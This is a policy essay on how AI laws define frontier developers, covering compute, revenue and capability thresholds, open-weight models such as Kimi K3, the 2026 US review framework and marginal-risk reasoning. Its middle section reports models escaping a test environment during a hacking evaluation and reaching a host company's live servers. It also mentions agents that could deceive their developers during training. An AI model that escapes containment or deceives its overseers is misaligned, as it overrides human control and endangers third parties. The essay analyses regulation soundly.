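Under SB 53, the phone maker must publish a safety framework but the laboratory need not, even though the laboratory does far more frontier research. The federal bill exempts both companies. The phone maker spends too little on AI, at $600 million over 36 months, while the laboratory spends $6 billion over the same period but has not earned the required $50 million.

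Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, praised it for tying coverage to substantial AI research investment and sparing smaller innovators, according to a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The $50 million revenue condition does little more to spare smaller firms, because a firm that has already spent $1 billion on AI isn't small. Removing the condition from the middle tier would cover the laboratory and still exclude the phone maker.

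The AI Kill Switch Act, another federal bill, treats revenue and free computing time differently. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system if training it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The training threshold would count the institute's free supercomputer time, while the revenue threshold would exclude the phone maker's handset sales. Because the bill requires both conditions, it would not cover a very capable system that earned little. This would often apply to open-weight models, since people can download them without paying the developer.

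### Combining a model test with duties on the firm

A law can use a model-based test to decide which firms it covers, then apply its duties to the whole firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a version that would cover any firm with a single model trained using more than 10^26 FLOP, or using compute costing at least $100 million. The firm would then have to address insider threats, governance and internal use, including risks unrelated to the model that triggered coverage. They call this a sensible intermediate step towards a rule based fully on the firm.

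Defining the frontier by developer makes it clear who a law covers and allows duties that reach beyond individual models. Adding a revenue or spending test, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do, also spares smaller developers the most expensive duties. Utah's HB 286 used the same combination, with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state senate after the White House opposed it.

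A definition that first requires a developer to have trained a large enough model has the same faults as a compute threshold. Moonshot probably trained Kimi K3 with fewer than 10^26 operations. If so, and if it has not trained or begun to train a larger model, it is not a frontier developer under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, however much it spends or earns. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording would cover Moonshot if its yearly research spending exceeded $1 billion, regardless of the size of its training runs.

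A legislature could avoid this by covering any firm that passes either test. In the example above, the compute test would then cover the institute and the spending test would cover the laboratory. A firm like Moonshot would need to pass only one of the two. The drawback is that the law would cover more firms, including some that spend heavily without producing anything dangerous. Covering them would be easier to justify if the duties were light, such as reporting on tests the firms had already carried out.

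If the FRONTIER Act passed, the official in charge could raise its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but could not lower them. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the official to consider improvements in algorithms, though these would normally be a reason to lower a compute threshold. If a dangerous open-weight model were trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover its developer.

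The bill also applies firm-wide duties less broadly than Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument suggests. A covered company's framework must apply to each of its frontier models, and the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of those models. A very large developer's framework would not have to cover a small open-weight model trained with 10^25 operations. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights but does not mention the theft of an algorithm, one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's main examples. The bill covers internal use more fully. Large developers must report on its risks every three months or on another agreed schedule, and the largest developers' verifiers must also examine those risks.

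## Whether open-weight releases undermine developer-based definitions

Developer-based definitions put the heaviest duties on a few rich companies, which makes most sense if only rich companies can build models near the frontier. Several open-weight developers now publish models a few months behind the leaders, so these definitions may cover too few firms. That criticism is partly right, but American rules exclude most of these models for their low training compute, whatever the developer's size, and the largest firms still create risks of their own.

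### The argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Developer-based rules assume that only a few rich firms can supply capability near the frontier.
2. Firms too small for those rules now publish models close to the frontier.
3. A published model gives its capability to people who have no safety duties.
4. The rules therefore miss a growing share of the risk.

Ball and Ramakrishnan explicitly assume that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that few companies make them. Caputo finds a similar assumption behind the EU AI Act. He argued in 2025 that the Act's definition of a covered model was so unclear that officials would probably rely on knowing which companies were leading, and examine each new OpenAI model as it appeared.

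A size test can also have a purpose that doesn't depend on this assumption. A California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to a bill's compute test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Bommasani and colleagues mention exempting firms with few employees, which may lack the staff to comply. Legislators can want to spare small firms these burdens and still believe that one could build a dangerous model, in which case they would be accepting some risk in return for more competition.

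*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that smaller firms should catch up because extra compute brings diminishing returns. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute removes 30 per cent of a model's avoidable prediction error, and that the leader always uses ten times as much compute as the follower. If the follower's error is 10, the leader's is 7. After both have multiplied their compute by 100, the errors are 4.9 and 3.4. The leader still uses ten times as much compute, but the gap in error has halved from 3 to about 1.5.

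In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), Hedlin points out that users can often remove an open-weight model's guardrails easily and that the developer can't recall a downloaded copy. He concludes that open-weight models will probably need a different system of safety rules.

Two of the same works support this conclusion. Caputo warned that if many more companies produced frontier models, a general sense of which ones mattered would no longer be enough. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues that limits on total compute may not stop frontier capability from becoming available everywhere, so governments would need either new targets or far more capacity for monitoring. The paper criticizes compute thresholds, but its criticism also applies to spending tests, which are meant to identify the same large developers.

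Others have drawn different lessons from the same releases. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Moonshot's model strengthened the investor David Sacks' case against AI regulation in general. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a July 2026 commentary from Truth on the Market, argues that policymakers should recognise that firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse.

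### How strong the claim about smaller firms is

There is good evidence that a model can come close to the frontier on a modest training run. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, a closed model released six months earlier, is 5 × 10^26, about 86 times as much. Yet the two score almost the same on Epoch's general index, 148.2 for Kimi K2.5 and 147.4 for Grok 4. At Heim and Koessler's low rental price, the computing would cost about $4 million for the Kimi run and about $350 million for the Grok run. Neither figure includes salaries, failed experiments or idle chip time.

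A newer example is *K2-Horizon (2026)*, whose largest open-weight model uses 23 billion of its 375 billion weights at a time. In its developers' own results, published in November, the model beat two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a banking test set but was well behind on expert-level science. It would need about 725 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the world's estimated stock of usable text.

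thezvi's *On Kimi K3* criticised commentators who took the model's position on a single leaderboard as proof that America had lost its lead. The argument against developer-based rules doesn't depend on America having lost its lead, since a model several months behind the frontier can still be dangerous.

The case that open-weight releases undermine developer-based definitions depends on the gap between open and closed models staying small, and the evidence on that is mixed. Epoch's estimates of the average gap show no sign of the shrinking advantage that *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* predicts. Moonshot expected the gap to widen if open-weight developers carried on as before. According to genaiassembling's summary in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argued that most of them had stayed at around a trillion weights while improving post-training, so their models would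 become more alike and fall further behind the best closed ones. Moonshot responded by building a much larger model. If it is right, staying near the frontier will get more expensive, and fewer small firms will manage it.

It is also uncertain whether these developers are too small for the rules. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American. The pause shows a shortage of chips, but a company with more customers than it can serve may also have fast-growing revenue, and it could cross a revenue threshold without becoming more dangerous.

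In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. He also claimed that Moonshot used export-controlled NVIDIA servers in Thailand, according to Truth on the Market. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for regulating firms, doubted that distillation could explain the model's performance. If Kratsios is right, part of Kimi K3's capability depended on Anthropic's spending, and a rule requiring large developers to guard their services against distillation could also slow developers like Moonshot, though it would not affect models already published.

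### Six models and three definitions

The table below compares six open-weight models against one definition of each kind. The compute test is the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The capability test, from Brundage and colleagues, counts a model as frontier if it is at most a year behind the best. The developer test is Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion a year in AI research spending. "Est." marks an estimate or inference, and "unconfirmed" marks a figure or result that is still unsettled.

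| Model and developer | Developer's yearly revenue | Training compute, FLOP | Capability lag at release | Compute test | Capability test | Developer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot | unconfirmed | 1 to 2 × 10^25 (est.) | about 3 months (est.) | outside (est.) | inside | unconfirmed |
| GLM-5.3, Z.ai | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | 6 to 7 months, hacking only (est.) | unconfirmed | inside (est.) | unconfirmed |
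| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek | unconfirmed | 5 to 9 × 10^24 (est.) | 5 months, short hacking tasks only (est.) | outside (est.) | inside (est.) | unconfirmed |
| Mistral Large 4, Mistral | unconfirmed | 5 to 9 × 10^24 (est.) | unconfirmed | outside (est.) | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI | above $500 million | 4.9 × 10^24 (est.) | over 6 months (est.) | outside (est.) | inside at release, outside by February 2026 (est.) | inside |
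| Muse Glimmer, Meta | above $500 million | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | outside (est.) | unconfirmed | inside |

The compute figures for Kimi K3, V4 Pro and Mistral Large 4 depend on an assumed amount of training data. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that the earlier Kimi K2 model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. With that amount, the standard formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K3, just below the EU's threshold. If Kimi K2.5 kept K2's 32 billion active weights, Epoch's estimate for it implies about 30 trillion tokens, which would put Kimi K3 at 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimates for V4 Pro and Mistral Large 4 use the same range of training data and 49 billion active weights each.

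These figures leave out reinforcement learning, which counts under American law. Moonshot did a lot of it; genaiassembling reports that the company created 51.2 million isolated test environments during training and evaluation. Even so, post-training would have to use more than four times as much compute as pre-training to bring the higher estimate to 10^26.

Muse Glimmer's place in the compute column is inferred from its size, since Hedlin gives it as an example of a model that can run on a personal device. Even a model with 30 billion active weights, which is a lot for such a device, would have to be trained on about 560 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

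None of the six models is confirmed to meet all three definitions. Kimi K3 and V4 Pro probably pass the capability test and fail the compute test. Unless their developers have begun a larger training run, California's law and the FRONTIER Act do not cover those developers, whatever their revenue. The two models might also fall outside a pure spending test, but confirming that would require knowing what Moonshot and DeepSeek spend. The table therefore contains no confirmed case of a model that is excluded only because its developer is too small.

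By contrast, the developers of the two American models are among the richest in the world and would easily meet the $1 billion test, but gpt-oss-120b is now well behind the frontier and used less than a twentieth of the compute that American law sets as the threshold for a frontier model. OpenAI would still have to report a major new danger it found in the model under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, but the FRONTIER Act would not require the company's safety framework to cover the model. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is only 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so OpenAI would have to qualify as a frontier developer under the American laws through some other model.

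"Open-weight developer" and "small developer" are different categories. Google has published the weights of Gemma 4 while keeping its leading Gemini models closed. The Chinese technology company Alibaba has done the same on a smaller scale. It published a Qwen3 model trained with about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP but kept Qwen3-Max, which used about three times as much compute, closed. A small company can also keep its weights private.

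A developer-based rule covers OpenAI, but people who download its gpt-oss-120b have no more safety duties than people who download Kimi K3. Under such a rule, only covered developers have a legal duty before publication. Lowering the revenue or spending threshold could extend that duty to more firms, but not to the people who use copies of their models.

### Replies in favour of regulating the largest firms

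The largest firms usually reach each level of capability first, so they can provide the first warning. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on hacking about four months after Opus came out. A thorough report on Opus 4.6 in February would have given governments a fair idea of what anybody could download in June. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect these firms to pose more serious versions of known risks and new kinds of risk, such as a capable agent that deceives its developer during training.

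This reply is strong if the rules are meant to show which capabilities are coming, but weaker if they are meant to make each dangerous model safe, because a warning about Opus places no duty on Z.ai. The leading developers also cannot warn of a model like the hypothetical Birch, which is dangerous because of its unusual training data and may have no counterpart among the best closed models.

Leading developers' internal systems pose risks even if no customer uses them. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their test environment during an internal hacking evaluation. The models chained several attacks on previously unknown software flaws and gained the ability to run commands on the live servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Truth on the Market describes the incident as a sign that even one of the best-funded laboratories struggled to contain its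 model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan described a related problem a year earlier. A developer might use a misaligned model to build new models or monitor its own security, and the misalignment could then spread through everything the company makes. Rules for published models would catch this late or not at all. But Moonshot also has internal systems, so the argument supports duties on large firms without showing that smaller ones need none.

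The July incident also casts doubt on the conclusion that developer-based rules miss a growing share of the risk. Published models add risk that these rules miss, and that amount may be growing, but the incident suggests that risk inside the largest firms is growing too. The missed share grows only if risk from smaller developers grows faster, and nobody has measured whether it does. Wide use is not a simple guide to risk either. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, expected the wide adoption of Chinese open-weight models to affect AI safety, but advised policymakers to find out in detail how people deploy them.

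Forkast offers a more practical reply, arguing that Kimi K3 is so difficult to host that only well-resourced users can run it, and that this difficulty is "in itself, a form of governance". Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the model's files at 1.56 terabytes, nearly 100 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Dell's page on the model lists a Dell server with NVIDIA B300 chips as compatible hardware.

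Cost limits casual misuse and the number of attacks that one person can run at once. It does little to stop a state or an organised criminal group, and an attacker can rent hardware for a few hours instead of buying it. In the October study of Firefox, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, which many criminals could pay. Smaller open-weight models avoid this cost barrier, although they are usually less capable.

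The lag also gives defenders time to prepare. With Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic tried to use Mythos's hacking ability for defence before others had it. In *Moonshot's Red Queen*, mtslive calculated that this head start lasted three months and ten days, until Kimi K3 appeared. The calculation treats Kimi K3 as equal to Mythos, but tests by UK AISI and CAISI contradict this, so the real head start was longer.

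How much a head start helps depends on what defenders do with it. If they get access to a new capability *a* months after a closed developer reaches it, and need *d* months to repair the weaknesses it finds, they finish before an open-weight model arrives only if:

a + d < lag

If defenders get access after one month and need four months for repairs, a lag of six months leaves them a month to spare. If the repairs take eight months, they are exposed for three. Software companies can sometimes write a fix in days, but customers may take much longer to install it, and the Firefox attacks exploited that delay. Defences against a biological weapon, such as a new vaccine or better ventilation in public buildings, would usually take far longer than any lag measured so far.

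Developer-based rules can make the lag before open-weight models catch up more useful by requiring leading developers to tell governments early about dangerous capabilities. The rules would then help against open-weight models they don't cover. They can't make the lag longer, and they depend on somebody having the money and authority to act on the warning.

### Ball and Ramakrishnan's concession

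Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipated much of this in 2025. They say under-inclusion is perhaps a more concerning objection to their proposal than evasion. They write that highly dangerous capabilities might spread so widely that models well behind the frontier could help a wide range of bad actors, for instance to make destructive biological weapons. Regulating the largest firms might then be inadequate, but they think it would still be necessary because the most advanced systems would continue to pose their own risks.

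On how to regulate everything behind the frontier, they admit that "we do not have any very good answer". They consider several options:

- If a manageable number of firms behind the frontier make the dangerous systems, a separate set of developer-based rules could cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the number would stay manageable for long.
- Governments could restrict the use and possession of powerful models. This would threaten personal liberty, and they seriously doubt that it would work without close international cooperation.
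- Society could invest massively in making critical infrastructure more resilient to attacks that use AI. They regard this as amply justified in such a world.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect resilience to depend partly on frontier AI itself, since the most capable models are likely to be the best at defence. A hospital network, for example, might use one to find and fix its own security flaws before an attacker with an older open-weight model finds them. The largest developers therefore remain important even when dangerous capability is widespread, which is why Ball and Ramakrishnan still want rules for those developers.

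Their condition has two parts, one about how far capability has spread and one about how dangerous it is. By the end of 2026 the first part was largely met. Several companies were publishing models that matched closed ones less than a year old, and anyone with suitable hardware could download them.

The evidence on danger differs by field. In hacking, Kimi K3's one completed attack on a simulated network and GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks show harmful abilities, but those abilities fall short of the widespread, highly destructive capability that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. AISI considered the closed models of April 2026 a large jump. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, they should reach that level in the last months of 2026.

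For biological weapons, the position is less certain and possibly more serious. Several companies could not rule out that their 2025 models would help novices, and some open-weight models have since matched the general ability of closed models from that year. Kimi K2.6, for example, scores slightly above GPT-5 on Epoch's index. A general score doesn't show that Kimi K2.6 knows as much about pathogens, but it is a good reason to test for that knowledge.

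In a July 2026 post that onusoz (2026) shared, Ball wrote that open-weight models as capable as Kimi K3 probably make the world "a bit more dangerous", but not enough for people to notice. At some point, he added, they will be capable enough for people to notice. He had used the model only a little, so this is an informed impression rather than a test result. He also works for OpenAI, which, as The Decoder points out, competes with open-weight developers. That would give him a reason to exaggerate the danger, which makes his low estimate more credible.

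The 2026 evidence therefore meets the condition on spread but only part of the condition on danger. This does not show that developer-based rules have become inadequate in the way Ball and Ramakrishnan feared, but incomplete evidence is a poor reason to delay investing in resilience. Hospitals and utilities may need years to replace vulnerable systems, and open-weight models have recently caught up with the leading models within months. Separate rules for firms behind the frontier would also be most practical now, while only a handful of developers publish models this capable.

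## Whether releasing the weights should change a model's legal status

A law on frontier models can exempt models whose weights are public, treat them like closed models, or require testing for them starting at a lower level of capability. In August 2026 the US government reportedly chose to exempt them from its new voluntary review. The usual arguments for open weights are good reasons not to ban them, but they don't justify publishing a near-frontier model untested.

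### Three possible rules

Suppose a government tests closed models before release if they score at least 100 on some measure of hacking ability. It could exempt open-weight models from testing, apply the same threshold to them, or set a lower one, such as 80.

| Model | Exemption | Equal treatment | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, scores 110 | tested | tested | tested |
| Open-weight, scores 110 | not tested | tested | tested |
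| Open-weight, scores 90 | not tested | not tested | tested |

Requiring a developer to test a model does not ban the model's release, and what the developer must do after a bad result is a separate question. The EU treats open-weight and closed models alike in its top class, because its open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

### The American review of frontier models

The American review began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up this procedure:

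1. Security agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models qualify.
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the two sides choose together.

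This definition is based almost entirely on capability and does not use training compute or revenue. It covers only hacking, so Birch, the invented model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, would not qualify unless it could also hack. The order does not mention open weights, and it states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence for developing or publishing a model.

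According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, one earlier draft of the order would have made the review mandatory, and another, which Trump declined to sign in May, allowed 90 days for it.

Officials finished the detailed framework by 3 August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) and discussed it with AI companies the next day. Reports of that meeting agree that open-weight models are exempt but differ on which countries' models qualify. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) described an exemption for open models made by US companies, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also described American models. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in the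 Straits Times, described Chinese ones. *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (Reuters, 2026) and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) did not specify a nationality.

These accounts are compatible if the framework exempts every open-weight model and each reporter stressed the part that mattered most to readers. Ramkumar's sources also said that the framework applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. On that account, a Chinese open-weight model would be outside the review both because it is Chinese and because it is open. But all of this comes from anonymous sources describing an unpublished text.

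The exemption may also be conditional. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American reports, adds that an exempt model could face review later if its capabilities jump. Officials might then return to a rule based on capability alone, but if they discover the jump after the weights are published, they can no longer review the model before release.

In August the exemption probably made little practical difference. Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking, so it might not have counted as state of the art anyway. The exemption could soon matter more, since open-weight models were on course to reach the hacking ability of April's closed models by about the end of the year.

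The policy had not visibly changed by late November. The framework was still confidential on 10 September, although OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The companies don't have to disclose the results or whether they took part. On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy had long been "strong support" for open-weight models (*Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*).

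Two other initiatives could still affect open-weight models. The Straits Times reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator in which companies would have a large say over safety reviews. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an executive order of 29 September required officials to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, by 28 November. It is unconfirmed whether officials met that deadline, or whether any definition they proposed distinguishes open models from closed ones.

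An exemption for open models also needs a rule about when it takes effect. Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 without giving a date for releasing its weights. If an American developer did the same, officials would have to decide whether a promise to publish was enough to qualify. If it was, a model that was still closed would avoid review. If the exemption started only at publication, the model would have to go through review first, so the rule would exempt very little.

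### An export rule based on published models

An earlier American rule exempted published weights and also used them to decide which closed models to control. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, officials would normally have approved exports to a list of favoured countries and refused them everywhere else.

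American export law generally does not apply to published technology, so the rule left published weights alone. It also freed any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. As ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out, this let the threshold rise with open-weight releases. In effect, a closed model needed a licence if its training compute C met this condition:

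C ≥ the larger of 10^26 and the compute of the most advanced published model

If someone had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have needed a licence. The reasoning is that a foreign government gains little from a closed model if it can download a better one.

However, the rule compared models by training compute, and a model trained with less compute can be more capable. Kimi K3 probably used 1 to 2 × 10^25 operations, so publishing it would not have changed the threshold. A closed model that was no more capable but had used 1.5 × 10^26 operations would still have needed a licence, even though anyone could download Kimi K3. An unusually efficient closed model could also have stayed below the threshold while outperforming every published model.

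The rule also exempted closed models built from open ones, unless the additional training exceeded the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. The one-quarter threshold would have taken effect only after someone released an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Companies never had to comply with any of this. BIS gave them 120 days to prepare, but on 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements took effect, it began rescinding the rule and told its officers not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement rule.

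### The case for exemption

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, is the broadest statement in favour of open weights. By 2 August, 235 companies and organisations had signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They included Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Mistral, and later OpenAI and Google.

The signatories claim that releasing the weights lets universities and start-ups build on an advanced model without paying to train one, and lets outside researchers examine how it behaves and find its weaknesses. They say customers can also keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on a single supplier. They argue that defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers already use advanced AI. Closed models, they add, are also dangerous, because thieves can steal them and outsiders may not notice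 when they fail.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer a published model to customers, so competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing.

These benefits depend on publication, so testing a model first would delay them but not remove them. A 30-day review starting at Kimi K3's launch would have added 19 days to the 11-day wait Moonshot had planned. That delay could matter to a hospital that needs the model to find security flaws in its own systems. The June order addresses this for closed models by giving trusted partners early access, and the same could work for open-weight models if the partners don't leak them.

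The letter is mainly an argument against a ban. According to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it on X to oppose a potential ban. The signatories favour "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" and want public money for shared testing tools. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

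The signatories' request for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" is hard to reconcile with testing before release. A regulator can wait for evidence that a closed model causes harm and then order the developer to restrict access, but by the time such evidence appears for an open-weight model, copies are already in circulation. The signatories' position would treat open-weight models almost the same as closed ones if a failed test counts as demonstrating harm, but would nearly exempt them if only actual damage counts.

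The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* rejects the belief that open models are riskier than equally powerful closed ones, and warns that restrictions would threaten innovation and liberty. It also argues for treating security concerns as concerns about AI in general, whatever the type of model. That is a good objection to setting a lower threshold for open-weight models, but it is also an objection to exempting them, because reviewing only closed models would also single out one type.

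The Manhattan Institute wants more open releases, but it also wants the models tested first. It proposes giving leading American laboratories protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that the models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, which leaves a narrow range of models.

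### Marginal risk and how to measure it

A more careful argument for leniency concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to assess it. An analyst should:

- identify the threat, such as a particular kind of cyberattack
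- establish how much of that risk exists without open models, and how good the present defences are
- look for evidence that open models add to the risk
- ask how easily society could defend against the addition
- state the uncertainties and assumptions

They found that research at the time was too limited to say how much risk open models added in most areas of misuse, which does not mean the added risk was low. They were also judging the models of 2023 and early 2024, which were much weaker than those of 2026.

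Comparing a model with what people can already use helps avoid overstating its danger. If a model gives a would-be poisoner the same instructions as a library book, its answer looks alarming but adds little danger. However, it is difficult to choose the right comparison. In the simulated attack that UK AISI and CAISI used, Kimi K3 completed six more steps on average than GLM-5.2, but no more than the best closed models.

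Safeguards and account bans keep attackers from using some of the measured ability of closed models, so comparing open-weight models with closed ones is misleading when assessing misuse. The relevant baseline is the ability an attacker could actually obtain, which is somewhere between that of the best open-weight model and the full ability of the best closed one.

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to measure how dangerous the model could become if a skilled attacker trained it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company did this training itself, making the model as capable as it could in biology and hacking. It then compared the result with closed and open-weight models on tests of dangerous ability.

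The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It may have added slightly to the biology capabilities already available from other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

This design is better than testing a model only as released, because others can modify the weights once they are published. However, OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, and the comparison with o3 is only as reliable as the company's own rating of o3. The result also doesn't extend to stronger models. Eight months later, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored above o3 on Epoch AI's general index, so developers could no longer assume that an open-weight model would be less capable than o3.

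The published 2026 tests are less demanding in this respect because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. Its results are therefore better evidence of what a user gets from the downloaded files than of what a determined attacker could make from them.

Low marginal risk can't justify exempting open-weight models as a class, because nobody knows how much risk a new model adds until someone has tested that model. It is a much more persuasive reason to let a developer publish a model once tests have shown that it adds little risk.

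### Whether marginal risk works as a ratchet

Judging each release against the last one also allows a series of small, individually acceptable increases in danger to add up to a large one, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

Suppose that the best open-weight model scores 60 on a test of dangerous ability, that 100 is the danger threshold, and that a regulator approves any release that adds no more than 5 points. If every developer adds exactly 5, the best score after *n* releases is:

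60 + 5*n*

The eighth release reaches 100, and the regulator has approved all eight. If a single developer had proposed going from 60 to 100 at once, the increase would have been eight times the limit.

Real releases don't improve by equal amounts, but the gaps are small enough to make this a practical problem. Kimi K3 completed six more steps of the simulated attack than GLM-5.2. Two more gains of that size would take an open-weight model from 17 steps to 29, slightly above the average of 28.5 for the most cyber-capable US models.

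The formula in the 2025 export rule could raise the threshold for closed models but not lower it. The threshold would have risen each time anyone published a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and more compute than any previously published model. A single developer in any country could therefore have loosened American controls on American companies.

Competition can speed up the ratchet. A developer may argue that a rival will publish an equally capable model next month, so its own release adds only a month of risk. The rival can make the same argument about the developer. Each then treats the other's future release as part of the baseline, and both publish models they could not have justified without counting on the other's release.

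Defenders of marginal analysis have a good argument when a new model adds nothing to what is already available. Once a 100-point model can be downloaded, stopping a second developer from publishing a model with the same score prevents little harm and deprives users of an alternative. A fixed limit would then restrict only the developers who obey it. But a model with the same score can still add some risk if it is cheaper to run or better at one dangerous task.

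A regulator can take account of the models already available, without letting each release justify a slightly more dangerous one, by asking two questions about each new model. Does it cross a fixed danger threshold, whatever else is available? If so, does it add anything to what an attacker can already download? OpenAI did roughly this when it compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and with a closed model whose rating was known. A model below the threshold could be released. One above it could be released only if it added almost nothing, and the regulator would have to measure that addition against what was available on a fixed date, so that small increases from successive releases added up.

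For instance, if the first model above the danger threshold scored 102 on the fixed date, a later model scoring 104 would count as adding 2 points. A model scoring 106 would count as adding 4, even if the 104-point model was already public. With a tolerance of 3 points, the regulator would approve the 104-point model and stop the 106-point one. If each model were instead compared with the latest release, both would add 2 points and pass.

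### The case for equal treatment

The Straits Times reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic declined to sign the July letter. According to Reuters, Amodei disagreed with parts of it and argued that sufficiently capable open-weight models could help people use public information to develop biological weapons.

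Critics of restrictions often make a simple version of the marginal-risk argument, which is that the relevant facts are already in libraries and journals. Amodei replies that a capable model could supply the skill needed to use them. Both claims can be true. An experiment could help settle how much the model adds by giving one group of novices the internet and another group the internet and the model, then comparing their results. A quiz about pathogens can't measure that difference.

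Critics point to Anthropic's commercial interest, since it sells access to closed models that compete with cheaper open-weight ones. The Cato Institute links the recent scrutiny of open models partly to leaders of closed laboratories who describe their competitors as inherently risky. Luther Lowe of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, told Reuters that a crackdown on open weights would hurt small companies trying to challenge established ones.

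The charge of self-interest is a fair reason to check Amodei's claims, but it doesn't refute them. Huang has an interest on the other side, because open-weight models broaden the demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a few large laboratories. OpenAI doesn't fit either pattern neatly, since it earns its money from closed models but signed the letter. The rule Amodei wants would also apply to Anthropic's own models, and a self-interested company would gain more from tests that covered only its rivals. However, a large company can bear a fixed compliance cost more easily than a small one.

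Treating open-weight and closed models equally follows from the earlier argument that the law should treat similar hazards alike. It gives neither business model an advantage, and regulators do not have to decide when a model becomes open. But equal treatment can mean comparing what the models are able to do without safeguards, or comparing what a malicious user could actually get from them.

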